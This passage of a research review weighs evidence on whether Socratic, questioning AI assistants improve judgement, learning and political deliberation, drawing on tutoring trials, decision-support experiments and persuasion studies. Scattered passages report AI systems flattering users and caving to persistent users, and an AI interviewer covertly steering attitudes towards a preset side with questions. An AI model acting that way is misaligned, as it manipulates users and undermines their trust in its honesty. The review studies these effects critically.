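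These scores also illustrate why judgement is hard to measure while people are using an assistant. Participants with support got between 56% and 58% right, but they would have got 71% by accepting every recommendation. When the AI is more accurate than the user, following its recommendations raises the score. A questioning assistant that made people think harder could therefore look worse than a direct-answer assistant that people copied, and the benefit of the extra thinking would be visible only on problems the AI got wrong.

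### Deciding before seeing advice

Another way to keep users thinking is cognitive forcing, which makes them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Someone who has already chosen an exercise for Natalie can compare it with the AI's recommendation, and may notice that the AI has overlooked her wish to be flexible. In the earlier experiments that Buçinca and colleagues review, people who had to decide first followed wrong advice significantly less often than people who saw a recommendation and explanation straight away, but they also liked the system less. *Augmenting Intuition* (Danry and Maes, 2026) similarly describes prompts for reflection as effective but effortful.

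The last row of the table shows a condition that combined cognitive forcing with a contrastive explanation. Participants chose an exercise, and the AI then compared that choice with its own recommendation. Participants followed wrong recommendations 59% of the time, so choosing first no longer had its usual benefit. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the explanation was more persuasive because it gave evidence against the participant's own choice.

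If they are right, asking for a user's view does not necessarily protect it. A system can ask for someone's reasoning and then use it to build a better argument against them, in which case the question aids advocacy. The protection that earlier studies found may depend on what the assistant does with the answer.

Participants who saw the contrast with what "many people" would choose felt more autonomous than those who saw an ordinary explanation, and about as autonomous as those with no AI. But they followed bad recommendations just as often as the ordinary-explanation group. Users' reports that they felt free are therefore not enough evidence for Premise 4, that a belief reached through questions is more the user's own.

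### Evidence for the user's own hypotheses

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision-support systems stop making recommendations. In his "evaluative AI", the user considers possible answers and the system gives evidence for and against each. For example, a doctor who suspects either pneumonia or heart failure could ask what evidence supports or contradicts each diagnosis.

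This reverses the roles in a Socratic conversation, because the user asks and the machine answers. It is closer to the list of considerations about the road charge, except that the user decides which options to examine. But if the system responds only to the user's hypotheses, a doctor who never considers a blood clot in the lung may still miss it. Assistants that only question the user's argument have the same limit.

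Tests of the idea have given mixed results. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that a system built this way did not improve performance, although it cites promising results from similar studies by Le and colleagues. It lists the underlying prediction model and the evidence the system generated as possible causes. It also notes that Miller meant the approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions, which usually require specialist knowledge.

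These explanations are reasonable, but they could be used to explain away almost any failure in a simple online task. The idea needs to be tested in the setting Miller intended, with practitioners who can generate several serious hypotheses and evidence good enough to distinguish between them. Until then, it is a plausible alternative to recommendations, but it has not been reliably shown to improve decisions.

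### Asking and hinting

These studies are hard to compare because each interface changes several things at once. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose treating an interface as a collection of cues, separate pieces of AI-derived information that can each influence a decision. They created eight kinds of cue for doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and combined them in seven interfaces. They then listened to 25 physicians think aloud about four difficult cases, three with an AI interface and one without.

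One interface let a doctor select a treatment plan and see the risk of death among similar patients who had received it. It did not recommend a plan, but it indicated when that risk differed significantly from the risk under other plans, so a doctor could work out which treatment the data supported. Even a list of treatments alone could remind a doctor of an option. The researchers could not remove every such cue, because an interface cannot show the risk of a plan without mentioning the plan.

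Some cues led the physicians to consider alternatives, and others helped them resolve contradictions or settle on a treatment. An experiment that compares one complete interface with another cannot show which cue made the difference. Sivaraman and colleagues note that explanations and similar features have had inconsistent effects on performance across studies.

None of their eight cues is a question, but a question can also contain several cues. Danry and colleagues' question about the Equality Bill invites the participant to think. It also points to the flawed step, from one bill to all government action, and its wording suggests that the step is doubtful. Participants without feedback had to find that step themselves, so the questions' advantage over no feedback may come entirely from such hints rather than from being asked a question.

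Hinting less easily explains why questions did better than explanations, because an explanation that identifies the flaw reveals at least as much as the question, and the AI's verdict reveals even more. The question format probably helped, whether because it made people think more, gave them no verdict to resent, or was worded more clearly.

Two further conditions would help to separate the effect of asking from the effect of hinting. One would show the same general question with every statement, such as "Does the conclusion follow from the reason?", which gives no hint. The other would replace the question with a pointer, such as "Look at the step from one bill to all government action." Any improvement would be due to asking if the general question worked as well as the specific one, and to the AI's diagnosis if the pointer did.

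Developers would have to respond differently to these results. A general question doesn't depend on a diagnosis that could be wrong, and a teacher could print it on a card, whereas a specific question is only as reliable as the system that chose its target. Most of the work in current assistants such as MAIKE goes into choosing targets, which makes sense only if a specific hint adds something that a general question does not.

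A label alone can change how well people detect bad reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people in the control condition rated online comments containing fallacies 1.47 points lower than sound ones. The gap was 1.28 points when a label attributed the comments to an AI and 0.42 when it attributed them to a human. Those labels described who wrote the argument, whereas the screen in Danry and colleagues' experiment labelled the feedback as coming from an AI system for assessing logic. That label may itself have reminded participants to pay attention to the logic.

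### A fallacy tutor that asks and refutes

In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how readily a working system can combine asking questions with arguing. They built the system, LFTutor, to debate with someone who thinks a fallacious passage is sound. In their example, the user believes the claim that a politician is unfit for office, and the evidence is that his friend was involved in scandals. The assumption connecting the two is that a friend's scandals reflect on the politician.

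LFTutor looks for the weak part of the user's defence and chooses one strategy for each reply. It asks for evidence if the user has given none, challenges the assumption if it is unclear, and refutes the argument if it is complete but flawed. If the user asks what is wrong with the passage, it explains. Another call to a language model checks that the reply follows the strategy. When this check was removed in tests with simulated students, leaving only the prompt to enforce the strategy, the share of dialogues that met the standard for requesting evidence fell from 96% to 55%.

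In the human evaluation, 20 participants debated passages from US presidential debates with LFTutor and with a more simply prompted tutor, for five to ten rounds with each. They rated both tutors from 1 to 5 on nine measures. LFTutor scored significantly higher on eight, including helpfulness, where it averaged 4.15 and the other tutor averaged 3.35. The tutors did not differ significantly on repetition.

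This small study measured how people rated the tutors and did not test whether people judged arguments better. Several of the measures also covered things Shi and colleagues designed LFTutor to do, such as request evidence and offer refutations. The simpler tutor was a weak baseline, since the researchers had another version whose prompt warned against common tutoring faults, and it did about twice as well in simulations. The simpler tutor was also instructed to convince the user that the passage was fallacious, so the evaluation compared two systems that both argued for a conclusion.

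The measures count it as a fault when the tutor changes its position. That is sensible when the passage is fallacious, because language models often give in to persistent users. But if the tutor has mistaken a sound argument for a fallacious one, it should change its position when the user gives a good reason. Some participants offered counterexamples, and a measure that rewards firmness cannot distinguish a tutor that resists pressure from one that ignores a valid objection.

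People who find a tutor helpful have not necessarily learned to manage without it. In the exercise experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Rani, Danry and colleagues found in a 2026 paper that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at recognising it. The paper appears on MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*.

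## Whether users learn more: tutoring trials

Researchers test for lasting skill by letting students practise with an assistant and then giving them an exam without it. If Premise 3 is correct, students who had to reach the answers through questions and hints will do better in the exam than students who could ask for the solution.

Researchers often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.2 SD, which is respectable in education, would lift an average student to about the 58th percentile. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a review of 747 trials in which the median effect was 0.10 SD.

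### Practice with GPT-4, then an exam without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which the journal PNAS published in 2025, reports the best-known trial. It took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

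Some classes practised without AI. Others used "GPT Base", which worked like the ChatGPT of the time, or "GPT Tutor", which gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions. Both tools ran on GPT-4. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, which had no AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used the chatbot as a crutch. The GPT Tutor students did about as well in the exam as the control group. Contractor and Reyes put the exam effects at −0.19 standard deviations for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor.

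In this trial, GPT Tutor's hints prevented the drop in exam scores that GPT Base caused, but they did not raise scores above those of the control group. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against citing the trial, as people often do, as evidence that tutors which withhold answers improve learning. If the control group had averaged 50 marks, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 41 and the GPT Tutor students about 50. A school that has already decided to use one of the two chatbots would do better with GPT Tutor, but a school choosing between GPT Tutor and pencil and paper would gain nothing in the exam by buying the chatbot.

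Practice scores can also be a misleading measure of learning. GPT Tutor more than doubled students' marks while they had it, but the improvement did not carry over to the exam. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI themselves overestimated how much they had learned.

Besides refusing to give solutions, GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in offering hints that teachers had helped to design. The teachers' knowledge of where students go wrong may have prevented some of the harm. A hint such as "try factoring the left-hand side" also supplies part of the reasoning, whereas a Socratic tutor would ask the student what she could do with the left-hand side.

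Current models solve school mathematics far more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023, and it's hard to predict how that would change the trial's result. A better model makes fewer mistakes in its hints, but students who just want the answer can also rely on it more.

### When an ordinary chatbot helps

Ordinary chatbots often don't harm learning, which weakens the case for withholding answers. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the sessions allowed any AI tool and came with a ChatGPT account. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

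Students who were allowed AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher on the second, though the second result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students broke the rules by looking things up during the first test. More of them were in the AI group, and this difference may account for about a fifth of the gain on that test. Nobody broke the rules during the second test.

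Students most often asked ChatGPT to explain something. The few who used it only to do their writing handed in essays 1.5 SD better than the control group's. A week later, writing on their own, they did slightly worse than the control group. There were probably only about seven such students, so this is more an illustration than a finding. But it fits the crutch explanation and suggests that the Turkish result depended on students copying solutions.

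Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier trials that compared students who had AI with students who did not, on tests taken without AI. Students who had AI scored 0.19 SD higher on average. Some trials used restricted tutors and others used ordinary chatbots, and the results varied a lot. Still, it isn't safe to assume that ordinary chatbots harm learning, so a Socratic assistant may have to outperform a chatbot that already helps.

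One of the 14 trials tested a simple form of withholding help. Fischer and colleagues had 334 university students in Berlin study economics texts with or without a GPT-4-based tutor. Students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those without it. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than those without it, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two tutor groups may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that people learn more if help comes later.

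### Questioning compared with answering

The fairest test of Premise 3 changes only whether the chatbot asks questions or gives answers. Blasco and Charisi came close in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*. Their 122 students, aged 14 to 18 and from two high schools, worked on problem-solving and writing tasks with either a Socratic or a non-Socratic chatbot.

The Socratic chatbot significantly increased engagement and interaction but did not significantly improve learning. Students in general struggled to apply what they had learned to new situations once they no longer had the AI. Students have to type more to answer a string of questions, but they can do that without thinking any harder.

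Blasco and Charisi's nonsignificant result counts against a large benefit from questioning, but a modest benefit is still possible, so the result does not establish that the two chatbots taught equally well. If the students were divided evenly, a trial of this size would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.35 SD. Most of the exam effects in this section, including the harm from GPT Base, are smaller than that.

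Contractor and Reyes describe a larger trial by Bassner and colleagues (2026) with introductory programming students at the Technical University of Munich. The students did a 90-minute Java exercise with Iris, a tutor that gives scaffolded help, with unrestricted ChatGPT, or without AI. Both AI groups did better than the control group on the exercise. On a supervised knowledge test without AI, both scored about the same as the control group (−0.07 SD for Iris and −0.01 SD for ChatGPT), so the trial found neither harm from unrestricted ChatGPT nor a gain from scaffolding. The analysis covered only 275 of the 452 students who were randomly assigned, which makes the comparison less reliable, and one exercise may be too short to teach much.

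Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, which tested two tutors built on GPT-5 in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. One tutor answered students' requests with open-ended questions. The other made students improve requests that were vague or just asked for the solution, then answered them. In each of three lab sessions, students took a test before and after 75 minutes of programming. The analysis covered the 66 students who attended the third session.

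In the first session, students with the Socratic tutor did significantly worse on the programming tasks but learned about as much as the other group. In the second session, the groups did not differ in task performance or learning. In the third, the Socratic group's test scores rose by 0.72 SD more than the other group's. Brender and colleagues conclude that students need time to get used to Socratic guidance before they benefit from it.

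That may be right, but the Socratic group started the third session 0.52 SD behind, so despite its larger gain it finished only about 0.20 SD ahead. Students who happen to do badly on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, whatever happens in between, so part of the extra gain could be due to the low starting score. The third session was also the only one of the three in which the groups' learning differed.

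Afterwards, 52 students chose to use a version of the chatbot without either tutor's restrictions during a three-week course project. Those who had used the Socratic tutor were more likely to ask it for help with understanding, and asking for such help was associated with higher scores in an oral exam on the project. If the result holds up, Socratic questioning may teach people to use ordinary assistants well, which would matter more than a few extra marks in robotics because almost everyone will keep using such assistants. But teams of four were graded together in the oral exams, and students chose whether to use the chatbot, so it is hard to attribute a higher score to one student's questions.

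Favero and colleagues cite another positive result, a 2026 study by Namaziandost and Teng of people learning English as a foreign language. Learners who used a Socratic agent made larger gains in critical thinking and argumentation than those who used a generic chatbot or no AI. The larger gains might come from practice in arguing, which a Socratic agent requires and a generic chatbot offers only if asked. If so, an assistant that explained good arguments and then set exercises might have done as well.

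Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, getting students to work with the AI instead of letting it do the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. These results offer only partial support for Socratic assistants, because only Bastani's and Bassner's teams steered students with a tutor that limited its help, and only Bastani's found that it beat the ordinary chatbot. The other experiments used written guidance, a set sequence of prompts, or compulsory note-taking. Students can take notes on a direct answer, so some of the benefit that supporters expect from questions may also be available to people who are given an answer and have to do something with it.

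### MAIKE in the classroom

Favero and colleagues tested MAIKE, an essay tutor that diagnoses weaknesses in a draft and asks students about them, in classrooms at four Swiss secondary schools in June and July 2026. Students wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then spent about an hour revising it with MAIKE or a control chatbot. The researchers left out three of the 65 students because they had hardly worked on the task.

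MAIKE users spent 56% of their messages discussing ideas, compared with 44% in the control group. Overall essay scores rose for about the same share of each group, 12 of 30 MAIKE users (40%) and 13 of 32 control students (41%). Scores fell for three control students and no MAIKE users. MAIKE's questions were meant to strengthen the logic of the argument, but only 17% of MAIKE users improved on it, compared with 34% of control students. These differences in scores come down to a few students, so none of them shows that either chatbot was better.

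The control chatbot used the same language model and interface as MAIKE, kept the same separation between thinking and writing, and was also instructed not to give answers or write any of the essay. Because both chatbots withheld answers, the comparison can't show whether withholding them helps. It tests whether MAIKE's additional components (the diagnosis, the pool of questions, the notes on the student and the review of each revision) add anything to a single well-written prompt. There was no sign that they improved essay scores. They may have improved the conversations, although that difference was no longer significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

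Students also had the chatbot available while they revised the essays, so the scores measure their judgement with it present. Nobody asked them to write a second essay without it. Favero and colleagues say they did not measure durable learning or independent critical thinking.

MAIKE users who more often followed a discussion of ideas with a substantial edit tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.49), and control students showed no such tendency. This pattern is worth testing, but it was the clearest of 13 such comparisons in a small sample, and better students may both make such edits more often and improve more. If the link is causal, a questioning assistant should make sure that people act on their answers before it asks the next question.

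### Trials that varied something else

Several prominent trials used a Socratic or answer-withholding tutor and found good results, but did not compare it with a tutor that gives answers. The British company Eedi tested LearnLM, a version of Google's AI adapted for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. Students who needed help received either a prewritten hint or a conversation with a tutor, who was either a human expert or LearnLM supervised by one (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025).

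According to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), students who worked with the supervised AI solved 66.2% of new problems in later topics, compared with 60.7% for students of the human tutors. The supervisors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's draft messages with few or no edits. LearnLM had instructions to be Socratic and help students find their own mistakes, but the trial did not isolate the effect of this approach because it varied who did the tutoring. LearnLM also had detailed information about each student's earlier work, which a human tutor could not have read during a conversation. To learn whether the questions helped, Eedi would have to give half the students the same supervised AI with instructions to explain the mistake instead.

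In a 2026 trial in Taiwan, Angel Chung and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania taught Python to nearly 800 high-school students in a five-month online course. All the students used the same AI tutor, which did not give away answers. Half received practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem based on how the student was doing.

Students with personalised problems did better in the final exam than the other students, according to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*. They also practised for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the other students. The extra practice may explain the gain, though the researchers think the well-chosen problems kept students working. Beginners gained the most. The students were volunteers, many of them highly motivated, and the draft paper has not been peer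 reviewed.

Both groups had the same rule about answers, so the trial did not test whether the tutor should have withheld them. The groups ended the course at different levels because they practised different problems. Designers who debate whether a chatbot should ask questions or give answers may be neglecting the choice of practice problems, which may produce larger gains.

*Structured AI Socratic Homework in Higher Education* (Zabelina, 2026), a pilot at the University of Pittsburgh, had a weaker design. It compared 76 students who did AI Socratic homework in spring 2026 with 84 who had used a publisher's homework platform the previous autumn. The instructor, exams and grader stayed the same. The AI group did slightly better, by 0.26 SD, but Zabelina classified the two groups as statistically equivalent.

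These two findings are compatible, because "equivalent" here means that the true difference probably lies within a margin chosen in advance. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.57 SD, which includes both no effect and a large one. Students were also not randomly assigned, and those who take a course in spring may differ from those who take it in autumn. Even random assignment would not have separated the effect of the questions from that of the AI, because the pilot compared AI homework with a publisher's platform.

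*Scaling Socratic Dialogue with Generative AI* (2025), by the developers of the tool Socratic Mind, makes larger claims on weaker evidence. It reports "real learning gains" among 173 computing students at Georgia Tech, who used the tool to prepare for one of two course units. When one group had prepared for a unit with the tool and the other had not, their scores on that unit did not differ significantly. Quiz scores fell by about 12 points as the course got harder, but a separate analysis found that they fell by about 3 points less with the tool. The study did not compare the tool with a tutor that gave direct answers.

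Better evidence of gains comes from trials in ordinary lessons. Contractor and Reyes report that Google's LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone either to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. On a final test without AI, the Guided Learning classes scored 0.26 SD higher than the classes that had used no AI, whereas GPT Tutor produced no such gain in Turkey. But Guided Learning explains things and sets quizzes as well as asking questions, and an ordinary chatbot used in well-planned lessons might have done as well.

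*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial by far, with 7,200 students in 55 classes on applied science and technology subjects over three semesters. The researchers asked instructors to design AI support for their own classes, and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. In exams without AI, results improved by 0.26 SD when each class was counted equally and by 0.32 SD when each student was counted equally.

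Instructors built coaching agents with some form of Socratic questioning in 19 classes, and most of these agents made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before giving an answer. But instructors also built practice tutors, role-play exercises and guides to the course material, and Li and colleagues say that the trial is too small to separate the effects of these designs. One instructor complained that the chatbot kept answering the discussion questions even after several changes to the prompt. The trial shows that students can learn substantially while using AI that often makes them work first, but not that working first caused the learning.

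| Trial | What the researchers compared | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Ordinary chatbot, hint-giving chatbot, no AI | Nearly 1,000 high-school students | Exam without AI | Ordinary chatbot 17% below no AI; hints about level with no AI |
| Blasco and Charisi | Socratic and non-Socratic chatbots | 122 students aged 14 to 18 | Test scores | No significant difference |
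| Bassner and colleagues | Scaffolded tutor, ChatGPT, no AI | 275 programming students analysed | Test without AI | No clear difference |
| Brender and colleagues | Socratic tutor and tutor that improves requests | 66 graduate students | Tests after three labs | Socratic group gained more in the third lab only |
| Favero and colleagues | MAIKE and a simpler chatbot, both withholding answers | 65 students, 62 analysed | Essay revised with the chatbot | 40% and 41% improved |
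| Eedi and LearnLM | Supervised Socratic AI and human tutors | 165 students in all | New problems in later topics | 66.2% and 60.7% correct |
| Taiwanese Python course | Personalised and fixed problems, same tutor | Close to 800 students | Final exam | Personalised group did better |
| Zabelina | AI Socratic homework and last term's publisher platform | 160 students | Course exams | 0.26 SD in favour of AI; statistically equivalent |
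| Li and colleagues | Instructors' own AI designs and classes that waited | 7,200 students | Exams without AI | 0.26 to 0.32 SD better with AI |

### Why asking may not be enough

The trials support a narrow version of Premise 3. Students who would otherwise copy solutions are probably better off with a tutor that doesn't give them solutions. There is much less evidence that students who are trying to understand learn more from questions than from a clear explanation. The comparisons that came closest to testing this found either no difference or a difference in one session out of three, and they were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

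To explain the disappointing results, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* that students can succeed without learning when a tutor builds whatever they ask for, and can also fail without learning when it only asks questions. Research on "productive failure" finds that struggling with a problem first helps people learn only when somebody then pulls their attempts together, for example by comparing them with a correct solution. A tutor that only asks questions may never reach that step.

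Their own tutor, CoMeT, is designed to decide when to help. It divides a programming task into decisions, such as whether to add a surcharge before or after a discount. CoMeT first asks the learner to make the decision and points to where the answer can be found. If the learner doesn't use this help, it adds a specific hint, and then a contrasting example. After a fixed number of attempts, it gives the answer to that one decision and moves on. As soon as the learner uses the help, CoMeT returns to the lightest level. This is much closer to fading than anything in MAIKE or the commercial learning modes.

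In a test with 131 adults, CoMeT made as many demands on learners' judgement as a tutor that only asked questions. It gave the full answer in one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor. This is surprising because CoMeT's rules allow it to give answers, and it suggests that people press less hard for the whole solution when they can get part of it. Hou and colleagues compared how the tutors affected learners while they worked, but Premise 3 concerns whether CoMeT's users could write better programs without it. An exam the following week would be a simple way to find out.

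### From algebra to contested questions

Even an excellent algebra tutor might not help people think about the road charge. In algebra, the tutor can know what answer the student should reach. In the Eedi trial, LearnLM received each student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Nobody could write such an explanation for a resident who opposes the road charge, because opposing it is not a misconception.

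A maths tutor can ask a leading question such as "Did you remember to change the sign?" without objection, because it leads to the correct answer. But an assistant that asked the resident, "Did you remember the children with asthma?" would be using the same technique to push her towards a conclusion. The hints that protected the Turkish students from harm would be a form of advocacy if a designer used them unchanged in such an assistant.

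Maths exam questions also don't involve taking sides, so the exam cannot show whether people use a new skill only on arguments they already dislike. A useful test would give people flawed arguments for both sides of a disputed question and check whether they had become better at finding the flaws in the ones they agreed with.

A student who factors an expression wrongly also finds out when the answers don't work, while a voter who reasons badly about traffic policy may never find out, and friends who share her opinion may congratulate her. An assistant that withholds its assessment removes one of the few sources of correction she has.

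Improvement is also hard to measure. Two teachers scored the essays in the MAIKE study, and their agreement was no better than chance on two of the five qualities, the use of evidence and the fair treatment of other positions. These two matter most in an essay on a contested question, but Favero and colleagues had to drop them from the results. If trained teachers cannot agree on whether a student has treated the other side fairly, a trial would need better scoring methods to show that a chatbot had taught her to do so.

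Some skills probably do carry over to contested questions, which have factual and logical parts. Somebody who has learned to ask what else could have reduced London's traffic can ask the same kind of question about a crime statistic. Favero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang in which second-language writers who used a question-only assistant improved more in their use of evidence and handling of counterarguments than writers who received ordinary feedback from peers and teachers. Wang found no such advantage in how well the writers stated their own position. The trial was not fully randomised, and the assistant's questions came from a prepared bank, but it measured something closer to good judgement about a public issue than an algebra exam does.

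The weak results from tutoring are not strong evidence against using Socratic assistants for contested questions either. A resident who works out her own view of the road charge might value doing that even if a good summary would have taught her the same facts. Exam scores can't measure whether that is worth the effort or whether the assistant's questions changed her opinion.

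## What questioning does to opinions: deliberation trials

The main evidence on how Socratic questioning affects opinions comes from *Beyond argumentation*, an October 2025 working paper by the Stanford researcher José Ramón Enríquez. Its main result, from two experiments with 5,000 participants in total, is that people with extreme positions became more moderate after a short dialogue with a questioning AI. Other researchers have tested chatbots that argue, or that ask questions to persuade, and their results help show how much of the change is due to the questions.

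### Two minutes of questions about guns

Both of Enríquez's experiments ran on deliberation.io, an open-source website for public debate. Participants in the first one debated whether people with mental illnesses should have the right to buy firearms. The trial's registration, by Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, describes what each of five groups did:

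- One group had a Socratic dialogue. The AI asked open-ended questions about their stance and their argument, and gave no answers or opinions of its own.
- One group had no AI and wrote a paragraph of four or five sentences in support of their view.
- One group talked to an AI about their feelings on the issue, such as anger or enthusiasm, and it guided them towards a calmer or more neutral perspective.
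- One group had an AI that corrected their grammar and phrasing but ignored the content.
- One group waited for two minutes while a page appeared to load. That was about how long the dialogue or the paragraph took.

The Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than the written paragraph, the talk about feelings or the grammar correction. The comparison with the paragraph is the most informative, because people who wrote one also had to give reasons for their view. The AI's questions therefore had an effect beyond that of writing down reasons.

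Braley registered the trial on 26 February 2025, but the registration lists 6 February as the first day of the experiment and an end date only two days after Braley registered it. If those dates are right, the researchers may have collected much of the data before the plan was on record. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it is larger; the researchers planned to recruit 4,000 people for it.

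That experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements, and compared the Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction. Participants with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. These changes in behaviour matter because moving a slider has no consequences for participants, and some move it because they guess that the researchers want them to. The effects were largest for abortion, the issue on which supporters of the two parties had initially agreed most.

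A month later, the effects had lasted in some cases but not in others, and they had hardly spread to issues that participants had not discussed with the AI. Someone who rethinks abortion after a few questions does not seem to go on to rethink immigration on their own. This result concerns opinions and does not test skill, but it does not support the hope that people will pick up the habit of questioning themselves from a single conversation.

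Participants felt about equally in control of their views in every condition, so the questions did not feel like pressure. But people can feel free while an AI is influencing them, as participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment did when they followed bad exercise recommendations.

Neither experiment included an AI that argued for a position or listed considerations on both sides. The experiments show that questions moderate opinions more than several harmless activities do, but not whether an argument or a good leaflet would have done the same. The question has some practical importance because public bodies have begun to use the platform. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in July 2025 Washington, D.C. became the first US city to adopt deliberation.io, and that partners in Ghana have also used it. Socratic dialogue is one of the modules organisers can add to a consultation.

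### New perspectives or better arguments

Enríquez analysed the text of the conversations and found that participants' opinions moderated because they considered more alternative perspectives. Better arguments did not explain the change, although theorists of deliberation usually expect discussion to change minds by improving people's reasons. For example, a participant might begin by writing that people with mental illnesses are dangerous and should not own guns. After a few questions, her argument may be no clearer or more logical, but she may now mention a hunter who had depression ten years ago.

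An account of the platform by an overlapping team seems to contradict this. In *DELIBERATION.IO*, Pei, Enríquez and colleagues write that the dialogue substantially affected both positions and thoughtfulness scores, and that it helped participants create more thoughtful arguments. A difference in scoring may explain this. The registered thoughtfulness score covered clarity, coherence and depth, while the score that Pei and colleagues plot also includes diversity. If participants brought in more perspectives, the diversity component would rise even if the others did not.

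The arguments may also have improved, but not among the people who moderated their positions, in which case both accounts would be correct. Either way, the central finding is weaker than the finding that positions moderated, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a dialogue but not to consider other perspectives. People already inclined to soften their view may have been more willing to mention the other side.

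The new perspectives may not have come from the participants either. When an AI asks, "How would a hunter who once had depression see this?", it gives a hint, much as Danry and colleagues' questions did. If such hints produced the new perspectives, showing participants a short list of people affected by the law might work as well.

The effects were concentrated among participants who started with low confidence, tended to take cues from political leaders, and rarely talked to supporters of the other party. A supporter of Socratic assistants can read this as success, since people who had taken their opinions from others were now examining them. A critic can reply that people who follow politicians' cues are easy to influence, and may have followed the AI's cues too. The pattern fits both readings, and to choose between them Enríquez would need to know how the same people respond when an AI's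 questions favour one side.

The dialogue did not make people more extreme, which is a little surprising because it prompted them to give arguments for their own view. Sycophantic chatbots, which validate whatever the user believes, did increase both extremity and certainty in experiments described in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). Participants saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and a disagreeing one as biased, although the two were equally one-sided. An assistant that asks for someone's reasons and then praises those reasons could easily have the same effect. Developers who rely on user ratings might not notice, because the users would be pleased.

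### When the questioner wants to persuade

The clearest comparison of questioning with arguing comes from experiments in which the questioner also had a side. Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, published in PNAS in 2025, ran two survey experiments in the US. The first had 1,862 participants and concerned immigration. The second had 1,819 and concerned controversial topics in schools, including whether the government should do more to keep teachers' political views out of the classroom. GPT-4 tried to move people away from the view they had started with, and used one of four methods:

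- a single generic message containing the strongest arguments it could find
- a single message tailored to the participant's background, such as age, religion and party
- a conversation of six turns in which it argued for the opposing view
- a motivational interview of six turns

In motivational interviewing, a counsellor asks reflective questions so that clients, such as people who want to drink less, voice their own reasons for changing. The AI interviewer had instructions to help participants convince themselves of the assigned position, using their existing beliefs and experiences, and not to introduce new arguments. Participants in the control groups read or chatted about board games.

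The interview was often the least persuasive method, although Argyle and colleagues had expected it to be the most persuasive. The significant effects on attitudes averaged about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the generic message did about as well as the tailored one and the debate. The interview also moved attitudes significantly on schools, but not on immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points between methods, so the researchers would probably have seen it if asking people questions were much more persuasive than telling them things.

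Questioning therefore changed attitudes no more than arguing did, and probably somewhat less. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades best when it supplies a lot of information, since the interviewer had none to supply. However, each participant had only one short conversation, whereas a counsellor usually has more time and a client who has come for help.

A weak effect is better than a strong one for anyone who fears AI persuasion, but the result on schools is a problem for premise 2, that asking leaves the inference to the user. Participants in the interview supplied all the reasons themselves, and the AI still moved them, on average, in the direction it had chosen beforehand. Suppose a participant mentions her Polish grandparents and her son's crowded school. An interviewer who favours immigration can ask what the country gained from her grandparents, and one who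 opposes it can ask how the school is coping. Both are open questions that she can answer honestly.

Such an aim can be hard to see in a transcript. When Argyle and colleagues mapped the AI's messages by their wording, liberal and conservative messages were easy to tell apart for the other three methods, but the interviews for the two sides looked very similar. The difference appeared when another model summarised the argument in each conversation.

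Both research teams also found that participants became more moderate, although their questioners had opposite instructions. Enríquez's questioner had no position to defend, while Argyle's interviewer always pushed against the participant's starting view, so a successful interview usually made that person more moderate. An observer therefore cannot tell from moderation alone which kind of questioner someone has been talking to.

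### Arguing while listening

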